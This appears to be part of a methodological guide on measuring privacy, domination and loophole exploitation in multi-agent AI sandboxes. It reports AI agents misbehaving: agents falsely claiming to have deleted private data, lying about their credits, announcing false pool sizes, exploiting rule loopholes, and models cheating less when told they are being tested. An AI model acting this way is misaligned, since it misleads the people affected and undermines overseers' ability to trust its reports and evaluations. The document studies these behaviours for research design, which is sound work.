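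Complete logs are still valuable, both as evidence for a court and because they let readers check a study's claims. Shapira and colleagues made the Discord conversations and the agents' session records available for independent review. The *Suggestions* page on the study's website collects corrections proposed after checking the paper against the logs, with a separate label for claims that the logs contradict.

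At a minimum, participants should consent to being recorded, knowing what the experimenters record, who will read it and whether it will become public. Getting this consent was relatively easy in *Agents of Chaos*, where several participants were also authors, but it would be harder in a village. Participants who know about the log may also behave more carefully. And consent covers only the people who gave it. Lena can agree to the recording of her own messages, but she can't agree on behalf of a friend whose illness she mentions in one.

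Redaction protects such people better, though not completely. 404 Media's *Researchers Scrape 2 Billion Discord Messages and Publish Them Online* describes a dataset, drawn from 3,167 servers, that its creators claimed to have anonymised. Gizmodo's *Researchers Dump 2 Billion Scraped Discord Messages Online* points out that a reader may still be able to identify a person by piecing together a series of messages. Replacing each name with a fixed code lets a reviewer follow who told what to whom, but using the same code throughout also makes people easier to recognise.

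Removing too much also destroys the evidence. If the experimenters black out every account number, nobody can check whether an agent revealed a real one. Planted secrets like those in Jarvis's mailbox partly solve this problem, because the experimenters can search the log for an invented number and publish the result without exposing anyone. Searching works less well for hints, which can give away a secret without repeating the planted words.

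Two of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* supplied redacted copies of their own logs with little help from their owner. This saves work, but it lets an agent under investigation decide what its investigators see, so someone other than the agent should keep the original logs.

**Limited access** preserves the evidence and reduces the number of people who see it. Two reviewers who don't run the experiment could hold the full log, while everyone else gets a redacted copy. The software could also record every time someone opens the original. However, outsiders have to trust the reviewers. Giving everyone a log with the content removed, showing only who wrote to whom and about what, could still breach privacy. Ash disclosed only the senders and subject lines of most of the 124 emails, and that was already a breach.

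Deleting the log limits how long it can do harm, but deleting it too early prevents appeals and later checks. The experimenters should set a deletion date that falls after both and announce it when they ask for consent. They can keep logs of sessions that contain only invented people and planted data indefinitely.

Copies of private information may also remain after an agent reports deleting it. Ash reported that it had deleted a researcher's secret, but its owner could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website. After a complaint about the post that named six researchers, Ash removed their names from its memory files, but they remained in the conversation it was still working from. According to *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), another page on the study's website, three of the agents made 707 edits to their files in 335 sessions over 22 days, so a single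 name could survive in many places. Experimenters should therefore search the files, mailboxes, open conversations and backups themselves instead of relying on an agent's report that the information is gone.

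## Measuring domination

Domination is one party's power to interfere with others at will, whether or not it uses that power. For example, an agent that stores private information about everyone in a sandbox could use it against them. A log records what participants did, so an experimenter who wants to measure domination must also find out what they could have done.

### The agent that runs the only food store

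This definition follows the philosopher Philip Pettit. In his words, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, people are free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The standard example is an enslaved person with a kind owner. The owner may never interfere, but he could at any time, so the person still isn't free.

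"Arbitrary" here means uncontrolled, not random. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can keep her from drinking tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because she set the terms and he answers to her.

Suppose an AI agent runs the only food store in a small sandbox village. It gives every resident the same good meals and has never refused anyone. It still dominates the village if it could refuse someone tomorrow and nobody could overrule it or find food elsewhere. A second store or a rationing rule that the residents control would change this, but making the agent kinder would not. Pettit's followers mostly hold that only a being with beliefs and intentions can dominate, and people disagree about whether an AI agent is one. An experimenter can leave that question open by recording the power to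 refuse food and naming everyone who can direct its use, including the agent's operator.

Domination is different from inequality, influence and superior skill. If the residents grew their own food, an agent could own ten times as much as anyone else without having this power over them. Residents can ignore an agent that only recommends lentils. An agent that grows the best tomatoes has power over its customers only if they come to depend on it and can't buy elsewhere.

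Some philosophers object that freedom from domination is the same as being safe from interference. If the agent is certain never to refuse anyone, it is hard to say what the residents have lost. Pettit replies that the residents still have a master. An experimenter doesn't have to settle this dispute, because no sandbox can establish that an agent is certain to behave well. Even someone who cares only about actual interference needs to know what the agent could do when circumstances change.

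### A king beside the common pool

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) builds unequal power into a simulated commons called SovSim. Four AI agents running on the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. They take money in steps of $3. Every $3 earns the taker $1, and each agent also earns a quarter of what remains in the pool. Taking $3 therefore earns an agent a net 25 cents in that round and costs each of the other three 75 cents. The remaining money then doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left.

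Three of the four agents can always take up to $30 each per round. Borah varied the fourth agent's powers and ran each version five times with each of eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, which all have successors now. The last column shows the combined results for all eleven models.

| Version | What the fourth agent can do | Runs that lasted 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equals | Take up to $30, at the same time as the others | 52 of 55 |
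| Boss | Take up to $30, after seeing what the others took | 36 of 55 |
| King | Take everything left, after seeing what the others took | 15 of 55 |
| King with announcements | The same, and tell the others a false pool size before they choose | 7 of 55 |

Suppose the first three agents take $15 each from a full pool, which leaves $75. A boss can take at most $30, and the remaining $45 grows back to $90. A king can take all $75 and end the game for everyone. In a closer comparison of six models, the pool lasted 8.2 rounds on average with a boss and 4.5 with a king. The cap made the pool last longer without making the agent any more generous, which supports limiting a leader's power instead of relying on its character.

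Poor arithmetic does not seem to explain the collapses, at least among the six models that Borah gave separate reasoning tests. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of one test, yet its kings emptied the pool almost at once. Two models behaved much the same when Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names, so those words don't seem to explain the result either. But the 55 runs per version provide less evidence than 55 independent runs would, because Borah set the models to give their most likely answer each time, and for some models all five runs came out identical.

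A record of good conduct is weak evidence about how much power a ruler has, as GPT-4o's kings show. All five of their groups survived. The kings took roughly $15 to $20 a round for eleven rounds and then about $75 in the last, and their stated reason was that there was no longer a future to protect. The extra $60 earned a king about $5 and cost each of the other agents about $15. The king had the same power in every round, but the log of the first eleven rounds shows little trace of it.

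Borah considers GPT-4o the model closest to human behaviour because its kings took an average of $17.40 in the first round, while human kings in an experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker took $18.16. But the human kings played only one round, so they had no future income to protect. The twelfth round is the fairer comparison, and in that round GPT-4o's kings took about four times as much as the human kings did.

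Judging domination by conduct can even identify the wrong party. In Gemini 3.1 Flash's groups with a king, the other three agents exceeded their sustainable share in every round, while the king did so in only one of the twelve. The king looked like the most responsible member of the group, although it alone could have ended the game at any time. GPT-5's bosses looked dominant because they took about $30 a round while each worker took about $9, but any worker was also allowed to take $30.

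Control over information gave kings a further advantage. Across six models, kings announced a false pool size in 108 of 115 rounds. This is weak evidence of whether they would lie unprompted, because their instructions allowed false figures. The false figures did not make the pool run out significantly sooner for these models, but the share of the remaining money that kings took rose from 56 to 65 percent.

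### Fixed, elected and rotating managers

SovSim's agents could not remove a king, but *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gave some of its agents a way to replace their leader. Five AI agents play a public goods game. Each receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put in a shared pot, which grows by 60 percent before they divide it equally. One agent is the manager, and only the manager sees what each agent contributed. The manager can spend up to ten tokens on punishment and ten on rewards, and each token lowers or raises the target's earnings by three. Depending on the version of the game, the manager stays for all 20 rounds, faces an election every five rounds, or hands over to the next agent after every round.

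If everyone contributes everything, each agent earns 32 tokens in a round, and the manager can take 30 of them from one worker. The three arrangements differ in how long one agent can keep doing this. Over the whole game, a permanent manager could take 94 percent of a worker's earnings. A rotating manager gets only four turns, so it could take about 19 percent. An elected manager could take about 23 percent if the others voted it out at the first opportunity.

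When all five agents ran on the same model, they never replaced the manager in 27 elections, and groups of different models did so in only 4 of 48. Seyedin and colleagues explain that challengers split the opposing votes, so the manager could win without a majority. If nobody can beat the manager in an election, workers would be almost as exposed as under a permanent manager. But the agents may also have kept the manager because they were satisfied. To find out, an experimenter could make a manager punish someone who had contributed everything, let all the agents see it, and check whether they vote the manager out.

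Neither earnings nor punishments show the difference between permanent, elected and rotating managers. Agents gained an average of 302 tokens under permanent managers, 295 under elected ones and 299 under rotating ones across the six models. In another experiment, permanent managers ran on one model and their four workers on another, and none of the managers punished or rewarded anyone. The workers may have contributed because they feared punishment or because they were willing to anyway.

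Seyedin and colleagues credit the power to punish with raising the share of rounds in which Grok contributed from 16 to 100 percent, but the managed groups could also talk, and talking without a manager had already raised the share to 95 percent. The researchers ran each condition only two to five times and do not report how much the results varied. The experiments included no people, and no agent could leave its group. The researchers suggest that the patterns may carry over to mixed teams, because most models behaved the same when told that the other players were human. That result is evidence about the agents and doesn't show whether people would vote out a bad AI manager.

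### What the Gini coefficient misses

Wealth is easier to measure than power. For n parties with holdings x₁ to xₙ, the Gini coefficient is

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × n × total holdings)

Suppose four parties hold 10 credits each and a fifth holds 60. The fifth differs from each of the others by 50, and the sum counts each of those four differences twice, so it comes to 400. Dividing by 2 × 5 × 100 gives a Gini of 0.40, which looks moderate even though one party owns most of the wealth. With five parties, the coefficient can't exceed 0.80, even if one party owns everything.

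For Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues treat a Gini below 0.40 as a sign of a healthy economy if agents also give one another more than one credit per agent per day. They treat a Gini above 0.60 as substantial concentration. The three towns with survivors fell between these limits:

| Town | Survivors | Gini | Credits given per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Gemini | 10 | 0.51 | 1.40 |
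| Multi-vendor | 3 | 0.59 | 4.44 |

Akkil and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient over survivors only, and they warn that it is imprecise in such small groups. It can also be misleading, as in the multi-vendor town, where three agents survived and the coefficient was 0.59. With three holders, the formula reduces to two thirds of the gap between the largest and smallest shares, so 0.59 means a gap of about 88 percentage points. If they used this formula, the richest survivor owned roughly nine tenths of the survivors' credits, yet the town fell below their limit for substantial concentration. Counting the seven dead agents as owning nothing would raise the coefficient to 0.88.

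A Gini of about 0.5 among ten agents is also ambiguous. One agent could own 60 percent while the rest share the remainder equally, or five agents could own equal amounts and five nothing. A single agent stands out only in the first case, so experimenters should report the largest share next to the Gini. They should also add together the holdings of agents that one operator controls, because five agents with 20 credits each have a Gini of 0 even if three of them belong to the same company.

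Wealth matters for domination only if it gives its owner power over others. Agents in Emergence World needed credits to stay alive, so a rich agent's refusal to share could be fatal only to agents that couldn't earn credits another way.

### Counting decisive votes

A group that votes as a block can have more power than its share of seats. The Banzhaf index, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, counts how often each voter could change the result by switching sides. Suppose a sandbox council has seven seats and needs four votes to pass a proposal. Independent people hold four seats, and agents that always vote as their operator wants hold the other three.

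The four people can vote in 16 ways. The operator decides the outcome whenever one, two or three of them vote yes, which happens in 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 of the 16. Each person is decisive in only two cases, when the operator votes yes and the other three people vote no, or when the operator votes no and the other three vote yes. The people therefore have eight decisive positions between them, which brings the total to 22. The operator has 43 percent of the seats but 14 of the 22 decisive positions, or 64 percent of the voting power.

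Raising the threshold to five votes, roughly Emergence World's 70 percent rule, lowers the operator's index to 11/23, or 48 percent. But it also gives the operator a veto, because the four people can no longer pass anything without the operator's votes. If three votes were enough, the index would also be 48 percent, and the operator could pass any proposal alone. An experimenter who looked only at the index would think the operator weaker in both cases, so a report should separately list who can block proposals alone and who can pass them alone.

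The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely and doesn't account for who writes the proposals. Its users must also decide which voters form a bloc. Almost any few members of a group could gang up on another member, and if that possibility alone counted as domination, everyone would be dominated all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes one solution, which is to count only groups ready to act together, or "latent teams".

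Three agents that take orders from one operator clearly count as a block. Agents that belong to different people but run on the same model are a harder case, because they may vote alike without anyone directing them. An experimenter could calculate the index with these agents as one block and again as separate voters, and then ask one owner to instruct their agent to vote against the others. If the agent does so, the block is weaker than the voting record suggests.

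### Testing power that nobody has used

Experimenters can find unused power by reading the rules and the software's permissions, and then running a drill. They copy the sandbox, instruct a powerful agent in the copy to do as much harm as it can, and see who can stop it. Experimenters should tell any human participants beforehand that drills may happen, and refund any losses afterwards.

| Question | How to answer it | Reading that points to domination |
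|---|---|---|
| How much can one party take or withhold without anyone's agreement? | Run the drill and measure the worst loss to any member | At least half of what the member would otherwise have, or something they can't do without |
| Can those affected stop or reverse it? | Let them object during the drill, and time the result | No, or only after the loss is permanent |
| Can they leave? | Compare what a member would have after leaving and after staying | Leaving costs about as much as staying |
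| Can the party protect its power? | Check who can veto or change rules, counting each operator's agents as one block | It can block any new limit on itself |

One party dominates another if the first three answers all indicate domination. The fourth answer shows whether the others could end it by changing the rules. The limit of one half is a judgement, and experimenters should set their own before the first session.

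SovSim's king meets all three conditions. If the other agents take $15 each from a full pool, a king that takes the rest cuts their earnings for that round by 79 percent and ends the game, and they can neither stop it nor leave. A boss doesn't dominate by this standard, because it can cut their earnings by at most 32 percent, and any ordinary member can do the same. A permanent manager who can take 94 percent of a worker's earnings does dominate that worker. The food store's agent would stop dominating the village if a second store opened, even if every resident kept eating at the first.

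The second question needs a practical test, because a right to object may be useless. At Edge Esmeralda, for example, owners did not ratify the final split of the community fund before it took effect. In a drill, the experimenters could have an agent cut off a resident's food and record how long the residents take to restore it. If they need three days and the resident has food for one, they cannot reverse the decision in time. The experimenters should repeat the drill whenever the rules, the permissions or the number of suppliers change.

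Experimenters should still publish the Gini coefficient, the largest share and the Banzhaf index, because these help locate possible domination and show how a party uses its power. But low values don't rule out domination by a party that fails the drill.

Experimenters should also apply the test to themselves. In most sandboxes they can change any rule, end the session and delete any agent, and no participant can overrule them. Human participants are protected mainly by their ability to leave, so they should keep the money they have already earned if they withdraw.

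## Measuring loophole exploitation and ruling out faults in the test

An operator with several agents can use them to get around any rule that sets a limit per agent. This is loophole exploitation, meaning conduct that follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. It breaks no rule, so it doesn't appear in a log of violations, and experimenters have to measure whether the rule achieved its purpose. They also have to check that apparent exploitation isn't caused by a fault in their own prompts, software or scoring.

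### Four ways to overfish a lake

Suppose five operators each have one agent fishing a lake like GovSim's, where 100 tons of fish can sustain a total catch of 50 tons a season. A rule limits each agent to 10 tons a season. Its purpose, which the experimenters wrote down before the first session, is to leave at least 50 tons in the lake.

In all four cases below, the agents take 70 tons. That leaves 30, which double to only 60, so trying to take 70 again would empty the lake.

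| | What happens | Agents within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Open rule-breaking | One agent takes 30 tons and the others take 10 each | 4 of 5 |
| Honest misunderstanding | One agent takes 30 tons because it thinks the limit applies to each month of a three-month season | 4 of 5 |
| Loophole exploitation | One operator registers two more agents, and all seven take 10 tons each | 7 of 7 |
| Legitimate use of a badly written rule | The rule mistakenly allows 14 tons, and all five agents take 14 | 5 of 5 |

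Experimenters can compare two scores. The compliance score is the share of agents within the limit. The purpose score is the amount left in the lake divided by the 50 tons that should be there, capped at 100 percent. Here the purpose score is always 30/50, or 60 percent. In the case of the operator with three agents, the compliance score is still 100 percent, which is 40 points higher than the purpose score.

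The badly written rule produces the same gap, even though nobody has evaded it. Experimenters can tell the two cases apart by rerunning the season with one agent per operator. If an operator was using extra agents, the total catch falls to 50 tons and the purpose score rises to 100 percent. If the limit was too high, both stay the same.

An honest misunderstanding is harder to identify because it depends on what the agent understood. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) uses a narrower definition of exploitation, in which an agent deliberately misunderstands an ambiguous instruction to serve its own goals. It found that models do this selectively when a user's request conflicts with their existing goals. An honest misreading should occur whether or not it benefits the agent, so experimenters can write one ambiguous rule where the loose reading brings more fish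 and another where the strict reading does. An agent that picks the reading that brings more fish each time has probably noticed the ambiguity.

Limits per member are especially weak in a mixed society because it is easy to register another AI agent, while each person can register only once. Giving every member the same limit therefore favours whoever can run the most agents.

### What Emergence World's agents said about their credits

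In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues looked for "soft violations", such as deception or vote-buying, in which agents misbehave, arguably, through ordinary speech that no dedicated tool records. In the typical case, an agent told several neighbours that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent it one, while the ledger showed that it still had some. Mira, an agent in the all-Grok town, claimed to be dying while it held about 15 credits.

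Such a lie resembles loophole exploitation because it gains income from help meant for agents in danger, without using the theft tool. It is unclear whether the lie also broke a rule. The paper lists deception among the acts the rules prohibited. But it defines soft violations as conduct that no explicit rule prohibits, and the bans it reproduces from the prompts concern violence, theft and arson.

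To find these lies, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to scan all 70,489 logged actions in batches of 50 and flag possible deception. They then checked each flag against the credit ledger, the votes and the action log.

| World | Flags | Confirmed deception | Declared experiments | Not deception | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-vendor | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
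| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Claude town, which had no recorded crimes, had the most confirmed deception. The classifier flagged nothing there in the first nine days, so a one-week test would have recorded no lies or crimes. The 11 declared experiments were false claims that agents spread to see how the others would react. Akkil and colleagues set them aside because whether they count as violations depends on the definition.

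The figure of 18 partly reflects repeated messages and a longer run. An agent that sends the same lie to five neighbours produces five flags, and the Claude town's 29 flags came from about six episodes. Its agents told about 1.2 confirmed lies a day over 15 days, while the Grok town's agents told four in the roughly four days before it died out, or about one a day. The audit is good evidence that a town without crime can contain deception, but it doesn't show that Claude's agents were more inclined to lie than Grok's.

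### An AI classifier as a judge

Before the check, the Claude and multi-vendor towns looked about equally dishonest, with 29 and 28 flags. The check confirmed only 12 of the multi-vendor town's flags. The classifier could not consult the ledger, so it treated some truthful reports of theft or fire as inventions. It also flagged open offers to pay for votes as lies. All four of its flags against Claude-based agents in that town were errors of this kind.

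These errors affect some towns more than others. More real crime leads to more true accusations that the classifier can wrongly flag, so a violent town looks more dishonest than it is. Reducing every town's count by the same percentage wouldn't correct for this.

The ledger can prove that a statement was false, but not always that the agent knew it was. Two seconds after a transfer failed, Genome, an agent in the multi-vendor town, announced that it had sent the credit. Akkil and colleagues count this as deception, but Genome may have missed the error message. Their breakdown of that town's 12 confirmed cases also adds up to 13, with ten attributed to Gemini-based agents and three to Grok-based ones.

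Checking against records can also make a problem look smaller. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two completed vote deals and no completed bribes. Offering a bribe is itself questionable, so a report should include both attempts and completed deals.

The audit provides little information about lies the classifier missed. The classifier flagged every use of the punching, theft and arson tools, but those are easy to recognise by name. It received at most 300 characters of detail per action, and when a batch failed, the software recorded all 50 actions in it as clean. Checking a random sample of unflagged actions would help only if missed lies were common. If there were 100 missed lies among 70,000 actions, a sample of 500 would contain fewer than one on average.

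A classifier like this is useful for finding cases to investigate. Its raw flags should not decide a penalty or a ranking, and the absence of a flag should not count as proof of good conduct.

### Planting a loophole to see what the classifier misses

Experimenters can estimate how much a classifier misses by planting a loophole and recording its use separately. In the lake example, the software can record which operator controls each agent and hide this from the classifier. The experimenters then know every time an operator uses extra agents to exceed 10 tons, even if the classifier doesn't flag it.

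Suppose operators use the planted loophole 20 times and the classifier flags 12 of those cases, or 60 percent. If it also finds 30 confirmed cases of other exploitation, the true number is probably about 30/0.6 = 50, so it missed about 20. With only 20 known cases, the detection rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent, which puts the total between 37 and 83. The estimate also assumes that other loopholes are as easy to spot as the planted one, so experimenters should plant several different kinds.

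Old regulations are a good source of realistic loopholes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them from real regulations with later amendments removed. In one system, an airline ticket to a distant city can cost less than a ticket to the city where the passenger changes planes, so a traveller can buy the longer trip and skip the last flight.

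The researchers trained a language model to earn the highest score under each set of rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Its strategies matched 61 percent of the removed amendments. Some of these loopholes may have been in its earlier training data, since the real ones were public. In the invented worlds, the trained model found 52 percent of the planted loopholes, while drawing many plans from the untrained model found 61 percent. Language models can clearly find loopholes, but the evidence that this training makes them better at it is mixed.

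An agent's reports on its own behaviour are a poor substitute for independent records. When Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes as exploitative. Human judgement is also imperfect. Two annotators judging whether a strategy used a given loophole agreed on 83 percent of cases, so experimenters should prefer loopholes whose use they can count, such as extra registrations.

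### Repair the rule and see what happens

Once operators are using a loophole, experimenters can close it and see whether the operators stop or find another way around the rule. For the lake, they could change the rule to allow each operator 10 tons across all its agents. The operator with three agents might go back to 10 tons, or persuade two friends to register as operators and fish for it. Every operator follows the new rule in both cases, and only the purpose score differs, rising to 100 percent in the first case and staying at 60 percent in the second.

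The response also helps explain the original conduct. An agent that had misunderstood the rule should stop once the wording is clear, while one that finds another way to get the same 30 tons was probably exploiting the rule from the start.

There is some evidence that models tend to find new loopholes when old ones are closed. Liu and colleagues turned each successful exploit into a new rule and continued training the model. They did this for 100 rounds in five rule systems, and the model kept finding loopholes. In the systems for drug patents and credit cards, it kept the same basic trick and adapted it to the new wording. Raising the penalties up to twentyfold delayed the first exploit but had little effect on how many loopholes the model eventually found. However, this model was learning from its score throughout, and agents that don't train during an experiment may adapt less.

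Participants may also stop exploiting a loophole because a rule change makes them think somebody is watching. To check this, experimenters can give some groups a sham repair, which rewrites the rule but leaves the loophole open. If exploitation falls as much in those groups as in groups with a real repair, closing the loophole did not cause the drop.

### Agents that recognise the test

A planted loophole measures ordinary conduct only if agents would behave the same way outside a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested this with a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 percent). Fable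 5.2 still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that was not a trap. The work took only a few days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a newer model may avoid a planted loophole and still use an accidental one.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen on whether six models respect warnings. All six did so 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test than in roughly comparable real use. The models succeeded in 61 percent of attempts where they correctly guessed what the test was measuring, but in only 23 percent of those where they thought it was measuring resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material.

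Other results are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that a model's stated belief that it was in a test had limited effect on its answers, while Aranguri and Bloom found that such a belief made one model refuse more requests. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts. But cheema complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company barely estimates whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

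Discarding every transcript in which a model mentions a test won't remove all the runs in which a model suspected one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested in its tasks, and suggests that they probably sometimes noticed without saying so. A better approach is to tell half of the groups that they are in a test and compare how often each half uses the loophole. A large difference means that the planted loophole is a poor guide to conduct elsewhere. A small difference is less informative, because agents in both halves may have suspected a test.

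The loophole also needs to be plausible. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness of being tested depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario looks. A per-agent limit that someone forgot to extend to operators is a believable drafting mistake. Adding detail to the simulated town would not make an unlocked treasury with a sign on the door believable.

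### Faults that look like conduct

A scaffolding artefact, meaning behaviour caused by the set-up, can look like deception. If the software shows an agent an outdated balance, the agent may honestly say it has no credits while the ledger shows five. Akkil and colleagues ruled this out for Mira because Mira kept making the claim for longer than an outdated prompt could explain.

The most direct check is to fix the suspected fault, restart from a saved state and see whether the behaviour disappears. This is impractical for every odd event in a month-long run, so experimenters also need a way to sort events. They can log every change to the prompts, tools and software, and postpone changes that aren't urgent until a break between runs. Reviewers who don't know which model each agent runs on can then classify each event as the agent's behaviour, an immediate effect of a change, a delayed effect,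 or unclear.

The experimenters should decide in advance how many artefacts make a run unusable. One possible rule would accept a run as evidence about the agents only if reviewers attribute at least half of the events to the agents and fewer than 20 percent to artefacts. If more than 30 percent of events were artefacts, or more than 40 percent were unclear, the experimenters would draw no conclusions about the agents. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement. Publishing them before the run is more important, because a team that has waited a month for a dramatic result will be tempted to excuse the fault that produced it.

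Such thresholds don't guarantee that individual claims are sound. Even in a run with only 5 percent artefacts, the most quoted episode could still result from one of them, so experimenters should check important episodes separately.

### Count societies, not actions

Suppose experimenters want to know whether a repair reduces exploitation. They start eight agent-only societies, wait until the loophole is in use in each, and make two copies of every society. One copy gets the real repair and the other gets the sham. If exploitation is lower under the real repair in all eight pairs, a sign test, the same coin-toss calculation as for the swapped labels in court, gives:

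p = 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 2/256 ≈ 0.008

This is strong evidence, but with only eight societies, a single exception would raise p to 0.07. With five, even a unanimous result would give p = 0.06.

One society with a thousand logged actions allows no such inference, because the actions influence one another. One fire can lead to ten accusations, and one lie can go to five neighbours. If r is the average correlation between two actions in the same society, then m actions are worth roughly

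m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r at only 0.05, a thousand actions are worth about 20, and a million would still be worth only 20. An experimenter with a single society can't even estimate r, because that requires knowing how much societies differ from one another. The same problem affects Emergence World's 18 and 12 confirmed cases of deception, which come from one reported run of each town. The registered test in the road-choice experiment avoided it by comparing eight sets of rooms instead of 240 individual people.

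Eight societies that run on the same model and prompts provide evidence about that model and those prompts, so experimenters who want a broader conclusion need to vary both. They can't copy a society with human members, but they can form eight pairs of similar groups and toss a coin in each pair to decide which group gets the real repair. With five people in each group, that takes 80 participants.
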